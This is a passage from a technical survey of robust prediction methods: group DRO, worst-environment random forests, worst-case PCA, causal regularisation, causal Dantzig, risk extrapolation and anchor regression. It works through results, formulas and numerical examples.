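| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
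| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and hardly any on MultiNLI. Networks trained with and without group DRO classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. A network with no training loss in any group minimises both the average and the maximum loss, so the choice between them has no effect. The networks fail because they generalise poorly in the small groups. Waterbirds is a partial exception, because group DRO gained 17 points there even though both networks fitted the training data perfectly, so the path that training takes may matter too.

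Strong regularisation prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on squared parameters from its usual 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, or stopped training after a few passes through the data. The network then makes some training errors, and the objective determines which groups they fall in. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, pooled training reached only 36% accuracy on the training images of its worst group, while group DRO reached 97.5%. Regularisation without group DRO therefore reduced accuracy on the worst group. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

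Models still generalise less well on small groups than on large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to the training loss of a group with n_g examples. C = 2 worked best on Waterbirds, and it adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500. With the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by about one point.

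They also compared group DRO with a cheaper remedy, which draws examples from every group equally often. After tuning each method on validation data, they obtained these worst-group accuracies:

| Data | Pooled | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal weights achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks but failed on MultiNLI, where the network fitted the rare group very closely at the expense of the others. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points compared with pooling.

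In 2025 Freni and colleagues found a similar effect in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A tree sorts the observations into small cells, called leaves, and predicts one value per leaf. Adjusting these values protects the worst environment, but the benefit faded as the leaves got smaller. If a leaf holds a single observation, the ordinary value already fits it perfectly, so there is nothing to adjust. However, larger leaves, a form of regularisation, raised the worst-environment error of both the ordinary and the adjusted forests in these simulations, whereas regularisation had lowered the error for group DRO with networks.

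### Language models and people's preferences

The same objective can be used to train language models on the preferences of different groups of people. Each data point is a pair of answers to a prompt and a record of which one a person preferred, and the loss is low if the model ranks the answers as that person did. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that standard training methods typically assume uniform preferences or implicitly average over different ones. Ramesh and colleagues (2024), cited in *Projection Optimization* (2025), proposed a group-robust version of preference training. The 2026 paper instead changes how training normalises rewards when their distributions differ. Noise would again be a problem for a worst-group objective, because a group whose members disagree with each other could determine the model. If 90%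 of a group prefer the same answer, the lowest average log loss that any model can reach is 0.33, but in a group that splits 60 to 40 it is 0.67.

### How many examples several distributions need

Peng (2023) studies the data requirements of the largest-error objective in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*. There are k distributions, and the aim is a classifier whose largest error rate exceeds the best achievable one by at most ε. The answer depends on the VC dimension d of the allowed classifiers, which is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. Learning from a single distribution takes about d/ε² examples, so treating k distributions separately would take about kd/ε². Learning them together takes only about

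(d + k)/ε²

examples in total. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) achieves this up to logarithmic factors and matches a lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better. Peng's own algorithm comes within a factor that grows more slowly than any power of k/ε.

The term d/ε² is the number of examples needed to learn from one distribution, and all k distributions share it. The term k/ε² arises because measuring the error rate in each distribution to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples. With d = 1,000, k = 20 and ε = 0.05, the total is about 400,000 examples instead of 8 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

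The saving requires a learner that can choose which distribution to sample next as results come in. This is impossible with a fixed set of old hospital records, and the smallest hospital may still limit what can be learned. The final predictor may also have to combine several of the allowed classifiers, for instance by choosing among them at random. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* shows that requiring a single deterministic classifier from the original class can take vastly more examples. For networks large enough to fit any labelling of their training data, d exceeds the number of examples, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

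### Random forests for the largest risk

Freni and colleagues minimise the largest risk with random forests instead. Their simplest method grows ordinary trees, each on a random resample of the data, and changes only the leaf values afterwards. An ordinary tree predicts the average outcome of the training observations in a leaf. For a tree with leaf values θ_1, …, θ_T, the adjusted version solves

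minimise over θ: max_e (1/n_e) Σ_i (y_i − θ_t(i))²,

where the sum runs over the n_e observations from environment e and t(i) is the leaf that contains observation i. This is a convex problem, and standard interior-point solvers can handle it. For explained variance or regret, one subtracts a constant from each environment's error and solves the same kind of problem.

The conditions for an optimum show what the adjustment does. Each environment has a weight λ_e, which is positive only if the environment ties for the largest error, and the leaf values are

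θ_t = Σ_e λ_e s_et ȳ_et / Σ_e λ_e s_et.

Here s_et is the share of environment e's observations that fall in leaf t, and ȳ_et is their average outcome. An environment therefore has more influence in leaves that contain more of its data. Magging, which combines separately fitted models, gives each model one weight for all inputs.

Freni and colleagues give an example in which even the best weighted average of the environments' regression functions has a much larger worst-case error than another function. There are three environments and one predictor between −4 and 4. The regression lines have slopes of 3, −3 and 2, and the noise variance is 1. In the first and third environments 90% of the predictor values are positive, and in the second 90% are negative. The best weighted average of the three lines has a slope of zero, and its largest mean squared error across the environments is 49. A function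 with slope 2.4 for positive values and −2.4 for negative values reduces this to 18.28.

The formula does not determine a leaf's value if the leaf has no observations from the environments that tie for the largest error. This happened in fewer than 1% of leaves in the simulations, and starting the solver from the ordinary forest's values was enough to handle it.

One can also account for the largest risk across environments when choosing splits. In an ordinary tree, a new split doesn't affect the best values of the other leaves. When minimising the maximum risk over environments, a split can change which environment is worst, and therefore the best values of the other leaves. For each candidate split, the local method optimises only the two new leaves, while the global method re-optimises all leaves. Another option is to keep the trees unchanged and weight them unequally to minimise the largest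 error on held-out data.

Freni and colleagues compared these methods on simulated data with one predictor and three environments. Each row gives averages over 20 runs.

| Method | Largest error | Pooled error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 24.88 | 12.82 | 0.08 |
| Adjusted leaf values | 16.75 | 13.65 | 1.03 |
| Local splits | 18.06 | 14.71 | 7.27 |
| Global splits | 16.54 | 13.75 | 38.56 |
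| Tree weights only | 20.90 | 13.50 | 0.70 |
| Best possible for the largest error | 16.58 | 13.92 | – |

Adjusting the leaf values lowered the largest error by a third and raised the pooled error by 6%. Global splits took almost 40 times as long, and their improvement was within the margin of error. Local splits were worse than leaving the splits alone. Tree weights helped an ordinary forest but made the adjusted one slightly worse, probably because choosing them used 30% of the data. Freni and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting only the leaf values.

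Two methods can replace the interior-point solver, which sometimes fails to finish when there are many leaves or environments. One is the extragradient method, the trial-step algorithm that Guo and colleagues use for classification. The other is block-coordinate descent, which optimises 15 leaf values at a time and holds the rest fixed. When the interior-point solver worked, it took 1.05 seconds, compared with 1.92 for the extragradient method and 1.54 for block-coordinate descent. The extragradient method was as accurate as the interior-point solver, with a largest error of 16.76. Block-coordinate descent had a largest error of 17.36, perhaps because the blocks were small. As with the maximin estimator, changing a few values at a time can stall where two environments tie.

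Freni and colleagues also prove that the adjusted leaf values are consistent, meaning that as the data grow, the values approach the set of best values for the true distributions and the largest risk approaches its minimum. The proof assumes that the outcomes and leaf values are bounded and that every environment keeps a non-vanishing share of the data. The error from estimating an environment's risk is of order √(T/n_e) in the proof, so trees with many leaves need many observations even in the smallest environment. The theorem takes the leaves as given and covers one tree at a time, so it does not show that the splits are good or that the average of the trees minimises the largest risk. Averaging did reduce the variance of the predictions in one simulation, from 0.604 for a single adjusted tree to 0.018 for a forest of 100.

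### Comparisons with magging and neural networks

In another simulation, both the predictors and the regression function differed between the three environments. Freni and colleagues measured the integrated squared error of each fitted function relative to the function that truly minimises the largest error. Over 100 runs, the integrated squared error averaged 2.25 for the adjusted forest, 4.48 for magging with forests, 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 11.88 for group DRO with a neural network.

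They then varied the number of environments from two to eight, with five predictors and 2,000 training observations per environment. When the predictors had the same distribution everywhere, magging did about as well as the adjusted forest. When the distributions differed, the adjusted forest had the lowest worst-environment error throughout, and magging no longer reliably beat an ordinary forest. The neural network did worst in both settings.

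The group DRO network also did worst when all environments were identical. In that case minimising the largest risk and pooling have the same solution, so the poor result must come from the network or its training rather than the objective. The comparison is weak evidence of how group DRO performs on images or text, where networks are usually the better model.

For their test on real data, Freni and colleagues used the 1990 California census, with 20,640 small areas. The task was to predict the median house value from income, house age and four other variables, with counties as environments. They divided the 25 largest counties into five regional sets, trained on four sets and recorded the largest squared error among the five counties in the remaining set.

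| Held-out set | Ordinary forest | Adjusted forest | Magging | Group DRO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.474 | 1.279 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.950 | 0.929 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.352 | 1.337 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.944 | 0.768 |

The adjusted forest did best in four of the five sets, and three of its improvements over the ordinary forest were statistically significant. However, most of the gains were small, and in set II its largest error was 24% higher than the ordinary forest's. Across 200 random choices of five test counties, its largest error was lower than the ordinary forest's in 122. The advantage is real, but it isn't reliable for any particular set of counties. This is unsurprising because new counties need not be mixtures of the old ones.

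Forests that minimised the largest regret or maximised the smallest explained variance did better than the ordinary forest only in set II. The explained-variance version shrank its predictions towards zero. Freni and colleagues report only the worst-county errors for these data, so the 6% loss in the simulation is their best evidence of how much the adjustment worsens average performance.

### Low-rank approximation

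Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to principal component analysis (PCA) in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*. PCA summarises many variables by a few directions that preserve as much of their variance as possible, without predicting an outcome.

Suppose two equally large groups have three uncorrelated variables, with variances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in the first group and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. Pooled PCA with one direction picks the first variable, which captures 90% of the variance in the first group and none in the second. The direction (√2, 0, √3)/√5 captures 36% in each group, which is the largest possible minimum. Minimising the largest regret instead gives (√3, 0, √2)/√5, which captures 54% in the first group and 24% in the second, each 36 percentage points below what that group's own best direction would capture.

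The guarantee is wider than one for mixtures because it covers every mean-zero distribution whose covariance matrix is a weighted average of the observed ones, whatever its shape. Computation is harder than in ordinary PCA, where one can find the directions one at a time. In a three-group example from Fries and colleagues, finding two directions one at a time captures a variance of at most 0.583 in the worst group, while choosing them jointly captures at least 0.625. Fries and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which improves all directions together.

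One test of the method used data from FLUXNET, a global network of towers that measure the exchange of carbon dioxide, water and energy between ecosystems and the air. In each of 20 random splits, two directions were chosen using five regions and evaluated on eight others. The best version minimised the largest regret after scaling every region to the same total variance. It raised the smallest share of explained variance among the test regions in 16 of the 20 splits, with a median gain of 7 percentage points. On the training regions, average performance fell by a median of 7.5%.

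PCA with equal weight for every region also improved on pooling, though typically by less, so part of the gain came from reducing the influence of regions with many observations, much as equal group weights did for the image classifiers. Minimising regret did best here, even though the test measured explained variance. But in the housing data, the forest that minimised the largest error had the smallest worst-county error in most sets, so neither score is reliably better on new environments.

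Fries and colleagues extend the method to matrix completion, which fills in missing entries such as a user's ratings of films they have not seen. Their guarantee applies when the training data are complete and the new data have few missing entries, about 4% in one example. In simulations, the worst-case version still generally beat pooling when 90% of the entries were missing from both the training data and the new data.

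### Missing or badly chosen environment labels

All these algorithms require the environment label of each training observation, but not of new observations. Some errors in the labels may do no harm. Suppose that 20% of the labels in the two-group example are wrong, at random. Then 43% of the observations labelled as the second group come from the first. The largest-error solution is still (1, 0.5), because it is the least squares fit to an equal mixture of the true groups, and that mixture still lies between the two labelled groups. Once more than a quarter of the labels are wrong, both labelled groups consist mainly of the first group, and the solution moves towards the pooled fit. It is (1, 0.69) with 30% wrong labels and (1, 1.25) with 50%. Sagawa and colleagues also report experiments in which group DRO kept a high worst-group accuracy when the groups were imperfectly specified.

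Environment labels that are unrelated to the relevant differences give no protection, but they do not necessarily reduce accuracy much. When Freni and colleagues divided identically distributed data into five arbitrary environments, the adjusted forest was about as accurate as an ordinary one. Magging was less accurate because each of its forests used only a fifth of the data.

Labels that are too coarse are more dangerous than labels that are too fine, because a model can do well on average over a group but badly on a subgroup within it. If Sagawa and colleagues had grouped the Waterbirds images by type of bird alone, the 56 water birds on land would have been a small part of a group with mostly easy images. They could define better groups because they knew that the background was misleading. Very fine labels create small groups, which are easy to overfit and have noisy risk estimates.

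Without group labels, one can still guard against all distributions in a ball around the training data, but the predictions may be overly cautious. Liu and colleagues (2021), cited by Freni and colleagues, train one classifier, then train another with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. This works if the errors are concentrated in the neglected group, but if many of them are only noise, the second classifier will put more weight on noisy examples.

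If there are several candidate environment labels, such as region, year or measuring device, Fries and colleagues suggest comparing the pooled model's loss across environments as a quick check. Large differences are a sign of heterogeneity worth investigating. For prediction, it also helps to compare the pooled model with a separate model for each environment, because a high loss may only reflect noise.

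## Causal regularisation: protection against stronger interventions

Worst-environment methods protect against mixtures of the training environments, so their guarantee doesn't cover a change larger than any in the data. If one laboratory's test kit raises every reading of a blood marker by 1 unit, no mixture of laboratories contains a kit that raises them all by 3. Kania and Wit's causal regularisation extends the guarantee to such cases. It compares an environment with a shift to one without, and calculates how a predictor's risk would grow if the same kind of shift became stronger.

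### The model and the set of future shifts

In both environments the same linear structural equations produce Y and the predictors X:

- Y = β_PAᵀX + ε_Y
- X = β_CH Y + B_X X + ε_X + A

The causal parameter is β_PA. The vector β_CH holds the effects of Y on the predictors, and the matrix B_X holds the effects of the predictors on each other. The shift A is zero in the unshifted environment and never enters the equation for Y directly.

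The noise has mean zero, has the same distribution in both environments, and is uncorrelated with A. The noise terms may be correlated with each other, so the model allows for unmeasured causes of both Y and the predictors. The analyst needs to know which environment each observation comes from but does not need to observe A.

Kania and Wit then consider every future shift Ã that is at most γ times as strong as the observed one:

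E[ÃÃᵀ] ≼ γ E[AAᵀ].

The symbol ≼ means that, for every vector u, the mean square of uᵀÃ is at most γ times that of uᵀA. Mean squares grow with the square of the shift, so γ = 9 allows shifts three times as large. If the training data contain a test kit that reads 1 unit too high, γ = 9 covers kits that read up to 3 units too high or too low.

Even if every predictor shifts, the shifts may not cover every direction. Suppose two markers always rose together by the same amount in the shifted environment. The difference between them never changed, so the set excludes a shift in one marker alone, however small that shift is and however large γ is.

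### The worst-risk formula

Substituting the structural equations into the prediction error Y − βᵀX gives a part that contains only noise, plus a term vᵀA. The vector v depends on β and on the equations. Because A is uncorrelated with the noise, the mean squares of the two parts add up:

R_A(β) = R_0(β) + vᵀE[AAᵀ]v,

where R_0 is the risk in the unshifted environment and R_A the risk in the shifted one. The risk difference R_A − R_0 is therefore exactly what the observed shift adds. A future shift adds vᵀE[ÃÃᵀ]v, which is at most γ times as much, and the shift √γ·A reaches this limit. The largest risk over the whole set is

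R_0(β) + γ(R_A(β) − R_0(β)).

The unknown equations no longer appear, and we can estimate both remaining risks from the training data. For a fixed β, the worst risk is a straight line in γ that starts at R_0 and has the risk difference as its slope. This holds for any linear predictor, however it was fitted.

To see the formula as a penalty, write R_0 as half the sum of the two risks minus half their difference. The worst risk becomes

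½(R_A + R_0) + (λ/2)(R_A − R_0), with λ = 2γ − 1.

The first term is the pooled risk with both environments weighted equally, and the second penalises instability. Causal regularisation minimises their sum over β.

Without the penalty, λ is 0 and γ is ½, so pooled least squares is a worst-case method for shifts half as strong as the observed one. When the environments differ in size and a fraction π of the data comes from the shifted one, the pooled risk is R_0 + π(R_A − R_0), so pooling is optimal for γ = π. Pooling always gives some protection, but only against shifts weaker than the one in the data.

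### From pooled least squares to the causal parameter

The objective is quadratic in β and has an explicit solution. Let G_0 and G_A be the Gram matrices of the two environments, and let Z_0 and Z_A be the vectors of expected products E[XY]. With a plus sign for sums and Δ for differences (shifted minus unshifted), the solution is

β_λ = (G_+ + λG_Δ)⁻¹(Z_+ + λZ_Δ).

This amounts to weighted least squares, with weight γ on the shifted environment and 1 − γ on the unshifted one. The weights are equal at λ = 0. At λ = 1 the solution is the least squares fit to the shifted environment alone. This fit also minimises the worst-environment risk, because a shift can only add to the risk for every β.

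Beyond λ = 1, the unshifted environment has a negative weight. No mixture has negative weights, so this is where the method goes past the convex hull. A least squares problem with negative weights could easily have no solution, but the structural model prevents this. Kania and Wit show that

R_A(β) − R_0(β) = (β − β_PA)ᵀG_Δ(β − β_PA),

which is never negative and equals zero at the causal parameter. The objective therefore stays convex for every λ ≥ 0. In a finite sample the estimated risk difference can be negative for some β, and then the objective may have no minimum. Kania and Wit define their estimator as the shortest least squares solution of (Ĝ_+ + λĜ_Δ)β = Ẑ_+ + λẐ_Δ, which always exists. It converges to β_λ as the data grow, provided that G_+ is invertible.

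As λ tends to infinity, only the differences matter, and the solution approaches G_Δ⁻¹Z_Δ if G_Δ is invertible. This is the causal Dantzig estimator, which *Causal Dantzig* (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2017) had proposed for estimating causal effects.

### The causal Dantzig estimator

The estimator relies on inner-product invariance, which means that E[X(Y − β_PAᵀX)] is the same in every environment. Under the causal parameter β_PA, the residual is ε_Y. The shift changes X but is uncorrelated with ε_Y, so the expected product stays the same. Ordinary least squares chooses coefficients that make this product zero, but under the causal parameter it is usually nonzero if Y affects some predictors or an unmeasured variable affects both Y and X. Subtracting one environment's expected product from the other's removes this unknown value and gives Z_Δ − G_Δβ_PA = 0.

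Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of three predictors. Only X2 causes Y, while Y causes X1, X1 causes X3, and a hidden variable affects X2, X3 and Y. The two environments differ in the variance of the predictors' own noise, which is 1 in one and 4 in the other. With 1,000 observations from each, the estimate was (−0.04, 1.00, 0.03), compared with the true causal parameter of (0, 1, 0). Pooled least squares would give about (0.25, 0.37, 0.14) even with unlimited data.

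Instrumental-variable regression, the usual method when there are hidden common causes, would fail in this simulation. It compares the means of the environments, which are equal here. It also needs at least as many instruments as predictors, and two environments supply only one instrument. The causal Dantzig estimator compares second moments instead, so it fails if those are equal.

Random measurement error in the predictors also cancels if it has the same distribution in every environment, because it adds the same amount to both Gram matrices. Suppose Y = 2X plus noise, X has variance 1, and we measure X with an error of variance 1. Least squares gives a slope of 1, which is the best predictor in this environment, while the causal Dantzig estimator gives 2. The slope of 2 predicts better if later shifts spread X out widely, because the measurement error is then relatively small.

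G_Δ is invertible exactly when E[AAᵀ] is, which means the shift moves the predictors in every direction. With several environments, Rothenhäusler and colleagues require that every predictor shifts in at least one of them, and that no shift is confined to fixed combinations of the predictors it affects. They call this a rather strong condition, and it is hard to believe with hundreds of predictors. Kania and Wit's estimator doesn't need this condition when λ is finite.

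### An example with one predictor

Suppose Y has variance 1 and the only predictor is an effect of Y:

X = Y + ε_X + A.

The noise ε_X has variance 1, and A has variance 2 in the shifted environment. Y could be the severity of a disease and X a blood marker. The causal parameter is 0, because changing the marker does nothing to the disease. The two risks are

R_0 = (1 − β)² + β² and R_A = (1 − β)² + 3β²,

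so the risk difference is 2β². Minimising the worst risk gives β = 1/(3 + λ). The table shows what happens to the average risk over the two training environments, and to the risk in a new environment where the shift has a variance of 20, ten times the observed one.

| λ | γ | β | Mean training risk | Risk under a shift of variance 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.667 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.688 | 1.88 |
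| 5 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.797 | 1.09 |
| 19 | 10 | 1/22 | 0.915 | 0.955 |
| ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lowest risk in the last column is at λ = 19, as expected, since this corresponds to γ = 10. But that risk is only 4.5% below the risk of 1 from always predicting zero. In exchange, we lose most of the marker's value in ordinary conditions, where pooled least squares would have reduced the risk by a third. If shifts of this size are rare, few people would accept that loss for this protection.

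The first increases in λ raise the training risk much less. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 raises it by 3% and lowers the risk under the large shift by a third. Going on to λ = 5 raises the training risk by another 16% and lowers the risk under the large shift to 1.09. That is still worse than predicting zero, but λ = 5 is only meant for shifts with a variance of up to 6, where its risk is at most 0.875. Pooled least squares has a risk of 1.22 at a variance of 6 and does worse than predicting zero once the variance exceeds 4.

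The maximin effect in this example is 1/4, the same as the λ = 1 solution. The shift does not affect Y, so Y has the same variance in both environments, and the environment with the larger risk has the smaller explained variance. The maximin effect is therefore not causal here either, and its guarantee covers only shifts up to the observed strength. Minimising the largest regret gives 0.354, slightly more than pooled least squares, so it protects even less against a stronger shift.

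### Shifts that miss a direction or reach the outcome

The earlier chain X1 → Y → X2 illustrates how the direction of the observed shift matters. The noise variances are 10 for X1 and Y and 1 for the marker X2, and least squares gives the coefficients (1/11, 10/11).

Suppose first that the training data contain a test kit that raises the marker by 1 unit. The worst risk for a given γ is smallest at

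β2 = 10/(11 + γ) and β1 = 1 − β2.

For γ = 9 this is (0.5, 0.5), the predictor that protects best against shifts of up to 3 units. As γ grows, the solution approaches the causal parameter (1, 0), although X1 never shifted, because the penalty drives the marker's coefficient to zero and the regression of Y on X1 alone is causal in this model. If a hidden variable affected both X1 and Y, the limit would be a confounded coefficient, and nothing in the fit would reveal the confounding.

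Now suppose that only X1 shifts in the training data. The least squares coefficients sum to one, so their risk difference is already zero, and causal regularisation returns (1/11, 10/11) for every λ. This predictor is the right one for stronger shifts in X1, but it does badly under a new test kit that reads 10 units too high, whatever the value of λ.

The causal Dantzig estimator is not unique in this case, because every pair of coefficients that sums to one solves its equation. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that each solution's residuals have the same distribution in every environment whose shifts affect only the predictors that shifted in training, however strong those shifts are. But the solutions differ in accuracy, since the causal parameter has a risk of 10 and the least squares predictor has a risk of 0.91.

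For such cases they propose a version modelled on the Dantzig selector, an established method for regression with many predictors. It picks the β with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients for which Ẑ_Δ − Ĝ_Δβ is nearly zero. This favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients, but it cannot single out one solution in the chain, where all non-negative solutions have the same sum. Causal regularisation can, because for large λ it picks the most accurate of the stable predictors.

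The remaining danger is a shift that acts on Y itself. In the second training environment that Arjovsky and colleagues used, the noise in both X1 and Y has twice the variance. The risk difference is then

10(1 − β1 − β2)² + 10(1 − β2)²,

which is zero at (0, 1). A strong penalty therefore puts all the weight on the marker and none on the cause. This predictor is well protected against stronger shifts of the same kind, because its error is just the noise in the marker and its risk stays at 1 however much X1 and Y vary. But its coefficients are the opposite of causal, and the new test kit would raise its risk to 101. The worst-risk formula is still correct when a shift reaches Y, as long as the future shifts are stronger versions of that shift. What no longer holds is the link between stability and causes.

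### Several shifted environments

With more than one shifted environment, the simplest approach is to average their risks. *Worst-risk minimization in generalized structural equation models* (Kennerberg and Wit, 2023) replaces R_A with a weighted average of the shifted environments' risks, with weights fixed in advance. The explicit solution carries over, and the guarantee covers shifts up to γ times as strong as the weighted average of the observed ones. This may give too little protection in directions where only one environment shifted.

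Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients*, remove the need to choose weights. Their set contains every shift that is at most γ times as strong as some weighted average of the observed shifts. The worst risk over this larger set is

γ · max_i R_i(β) − (γ − 1) · R_0(β),

where R_i is the risk in shifted environment i. For γ = 1 the second term disappears, and the method is exactly worst-environment risk minimisation over the shifted environments. Including the unshifted environment in the maximum would change nothing, because it never has the largest risk.

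Both papers also relax the structural model by letting shifts act on Y and letting the structural coefficients vary at random between observations, provided they vary in the same way in every environment. This allows some kinds of non-linearity, such as a system that switches between several sets of linear equations.

Kennerberg and Wit's derivation has a gap. They combine the shifts themselves, as Σ w_i A_i with squared weights that sum to one, but their proof leaves out the products of shifts from different environments. If two environments each raise the same predictor by exactly 1 unit, the equal combination raises it by √2, so the mean square of the combined shift is 2 rather than 1. The formula is correct if we instead average the second-moment matrices of the shifts, which also seems to be the more natural definition.

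An example with two markers shows how the solution behaves. Y has variance 1, and each marker equals Y plus noise of variance 1. One environment adds a shift of variance 2 to the first marker, and another adds a shift of variance 8 to the second. The worst risk is

(1 − β1 − β2)² + β1² + β2² + γ · max(2β1², 8β2²).

At the minimum, the two shifted environments have equal risk, so the first marker gets twice the weight of the second. For γ = 1, the solution is (0.27, 0.14), with a worst risk of 0.59. Averaging the two environments with equal weights gives (0.29, 0.12) and a worst risk of 0.62. For γ = 10, the solution shrinks to (0.06, 0.03).

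The solution is unique under mild conditions. For each shifted environment, R_0 + γ(R_i − R_0) is a strictly convex function of β unless some predictor is an exact linear combination of the others. The largest of several strictly convex functions is also strictly convex, so it has only one minimum. Kennerberg and Wit prove uniqueness for more general risk functions, except for a set of parameter values with measure zero.

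Their estimator searches a finite list of candidates, since the minimum must lie either at the lowest point of one environment's function or at a point where several environments' functions are equal. The lowest points have the explicit form given above. When two environments tie, a candidate is a weighted least squares fit to both, with weights that make the two risks equal. Finding those weights requires solving for the roots of a polynomial whose degree grows with the number of predictors.

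No general formula exists for the roots of polynomials of degree five or higher, so Kennerberg and Wit use bisection. They divide the range that must contain all the roots into short intervals, keep those where the polynomial changes sign, and halve each one repeatedly. They prove that the resulting estimator is consistent if the number of halvings grows with the sample size.

However, the published algorithm appears to be reliable only in special cases. Where two environments tie, it minimises R_i without the R_0 term, which gives the same result only for γ = 1. In the two-marker example with γ = 10, the best of its candidates has a worst risk of 1.30, compared with 0.90 for the correct solution and 1 for predicting zero. The algorithm also considers ties between only two environments at a time. With three markers that shift equally strongly, each in its own environment, all three environments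 tie at the minimum, and the algorithm misses it. A standard convex solver avoids both problems, at least when there are enough data for the estimated functions to be convex.

The same idea works when the variables are whole curves, such as a temperature recorded over a day, instead of numbers. In an example from *Functional worst risk minimization* (2024), pooling data from two environments makes one of two predictor curves appear to affect the outcome when it does not. Minimising the worst risk for γ = 500 largely recovers the causal coefficients.

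### Risk extrapolation

Machine-learning researchers arrived at nearly the same objective without a model of shifts. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* starts from group distributionally robust optimisation, where the weights on the environments cannot be negative. Minimax risk extrapolation allows negative weights, down to some limit −c, as long as the weights still sum to one. The opponent who picks the weights then puts −c on every environment except the worst. For m environments, the objective is

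(1 + mc) · max_e R_e(β) − c · Σ_e R_e(β).

Suppose there are two environments, one shifted and one not. Under Kania and Wit's model, the shifted environment always has the larger risk, so the minimax risk extrapolation objective becomes (1 + c)R_A − cR_0. This is the worst-risk formula with γ = 1 + c. Minimax risk extrapolation is therefore the same as causal regularisation with λ = 1 + 2c, and both reduce to worst-environment minimisation when c = 0.

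The structural model gives the negative weights a meaning. A weighted combination of distributions need not be a distribution if one of the weights is negative. In the one-predictor example with normal variables, ten times the density of X in the shifted environment minus nine times its density in the unshifted one is −0.54 at X = 0. But the same combination of risks, 10R_A − 9R_0, is the true risk in a possible environment, where the shift has a variance of 20. This works because the expected squared error depends only on second moments, which change linearly with the variance of an additive shift. For other losses or other kinds of change, the extrapolated risk may not correspond to any possible environment.

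With three or more environments the two methods differ. Causal regularisation subtracts only the unshifted risk, while risk extrapolation also subtracts the risks of the milder shifted environments. Suppose we add a third environment with a shift of variance 1 to the one-predictor example. The causal regularisation solution for γ = 10 remains 1/22, because the new environment is never the worst. The risk extrapolation solution for c = 9 changes from 1/22 to 1/31, which corresponds to guarding against a shift of variance 29 instead of 20. The amount of protection thus depends on how many mild environments are in the data, which is hard to justify if the aim is to guard against a shift of known strength. For very large γ or c the difference disappears, since both methods then require equal risks in all environments.

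For practical use, the same paper recommends a smoother version, which adds a multiple of the variance of the risks to their sum. With two environments, the variance term penalises the squared risk difference, and the solutions lie on the causal regularisation path. The penalty weakens as the difference shrinks, so getting far along the path requires a very large multiple. In the one-predictor example, reaching the λ = 19 solution requires a multiple of about 9,200.

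*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also proves that equal risks can identify the causal parameter. In a linear model, three environments per predictor are enough if each sets that predictor to a different fixed value. Three values are necessary because the equal-risk condition is quadratic in that value, so two values could satisfy it by chance.

This result requires the noise in Y to be the same everywhere. If only that noise changes, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* shows that, in the chain, equalising the risks leads to the predictor that puts all its weight on the effect of Y, as causal regularisation did above. In simulations, subtracting the variance of Y from each risk, which amounts to using explained variance, did not solve the problem and made the estimates worse where the noise in Y was constant.

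The clearest case for extrapolation in that paper is an image task where the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its class in training. Colour is 80% accurate in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% accurate in the test data. Minimising the largest training risk gave 22% test accuracy, because colour is a good predictor in every mixture of the two training environments. Minimax risk extrapolation reached 66%, and a model that ignores colour could reach at most 75%. The task suits the method because the test environment differs from the training environments in the same direction that they differ from each other. On three standard image benchmarks without this design, the variance version did about as well as pooled training.

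## Other assumptions about how future data may differ

Causal regularisation needs an unshifted environment for comparison and a linear system whose equations stay the same. Several related methods make different assumptions, and so protect against different future changes.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use observed outside variables, such as the time, place or experimental batch of each measurement, which they call anchors, A. An anchor can affect the predictors, the outcome and any hidden variables, but none of these affects the anchor. The anchors enter the structural equations as an extra term MA, where the matrix M holds the effect of each anchor on each variable.

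For any β, one can split the prediction error r = Y − βᵀX into the part that a linear function of A predicts, P_A r, and the remainder. Anchor regression minimises

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γE[(P_A r)²].

With γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the solution is pooled least squares. A larger γ adds a penalty on errors that vary with the anchor. The solution can be computed by scaling by √γ the part of each variable that A predicts, leaving the rest unchanged, and running least squares. If the anchors are environment labels and γ is above 1, this scaling moves the environment means further apart.

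Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the largest risk over all shifts v with

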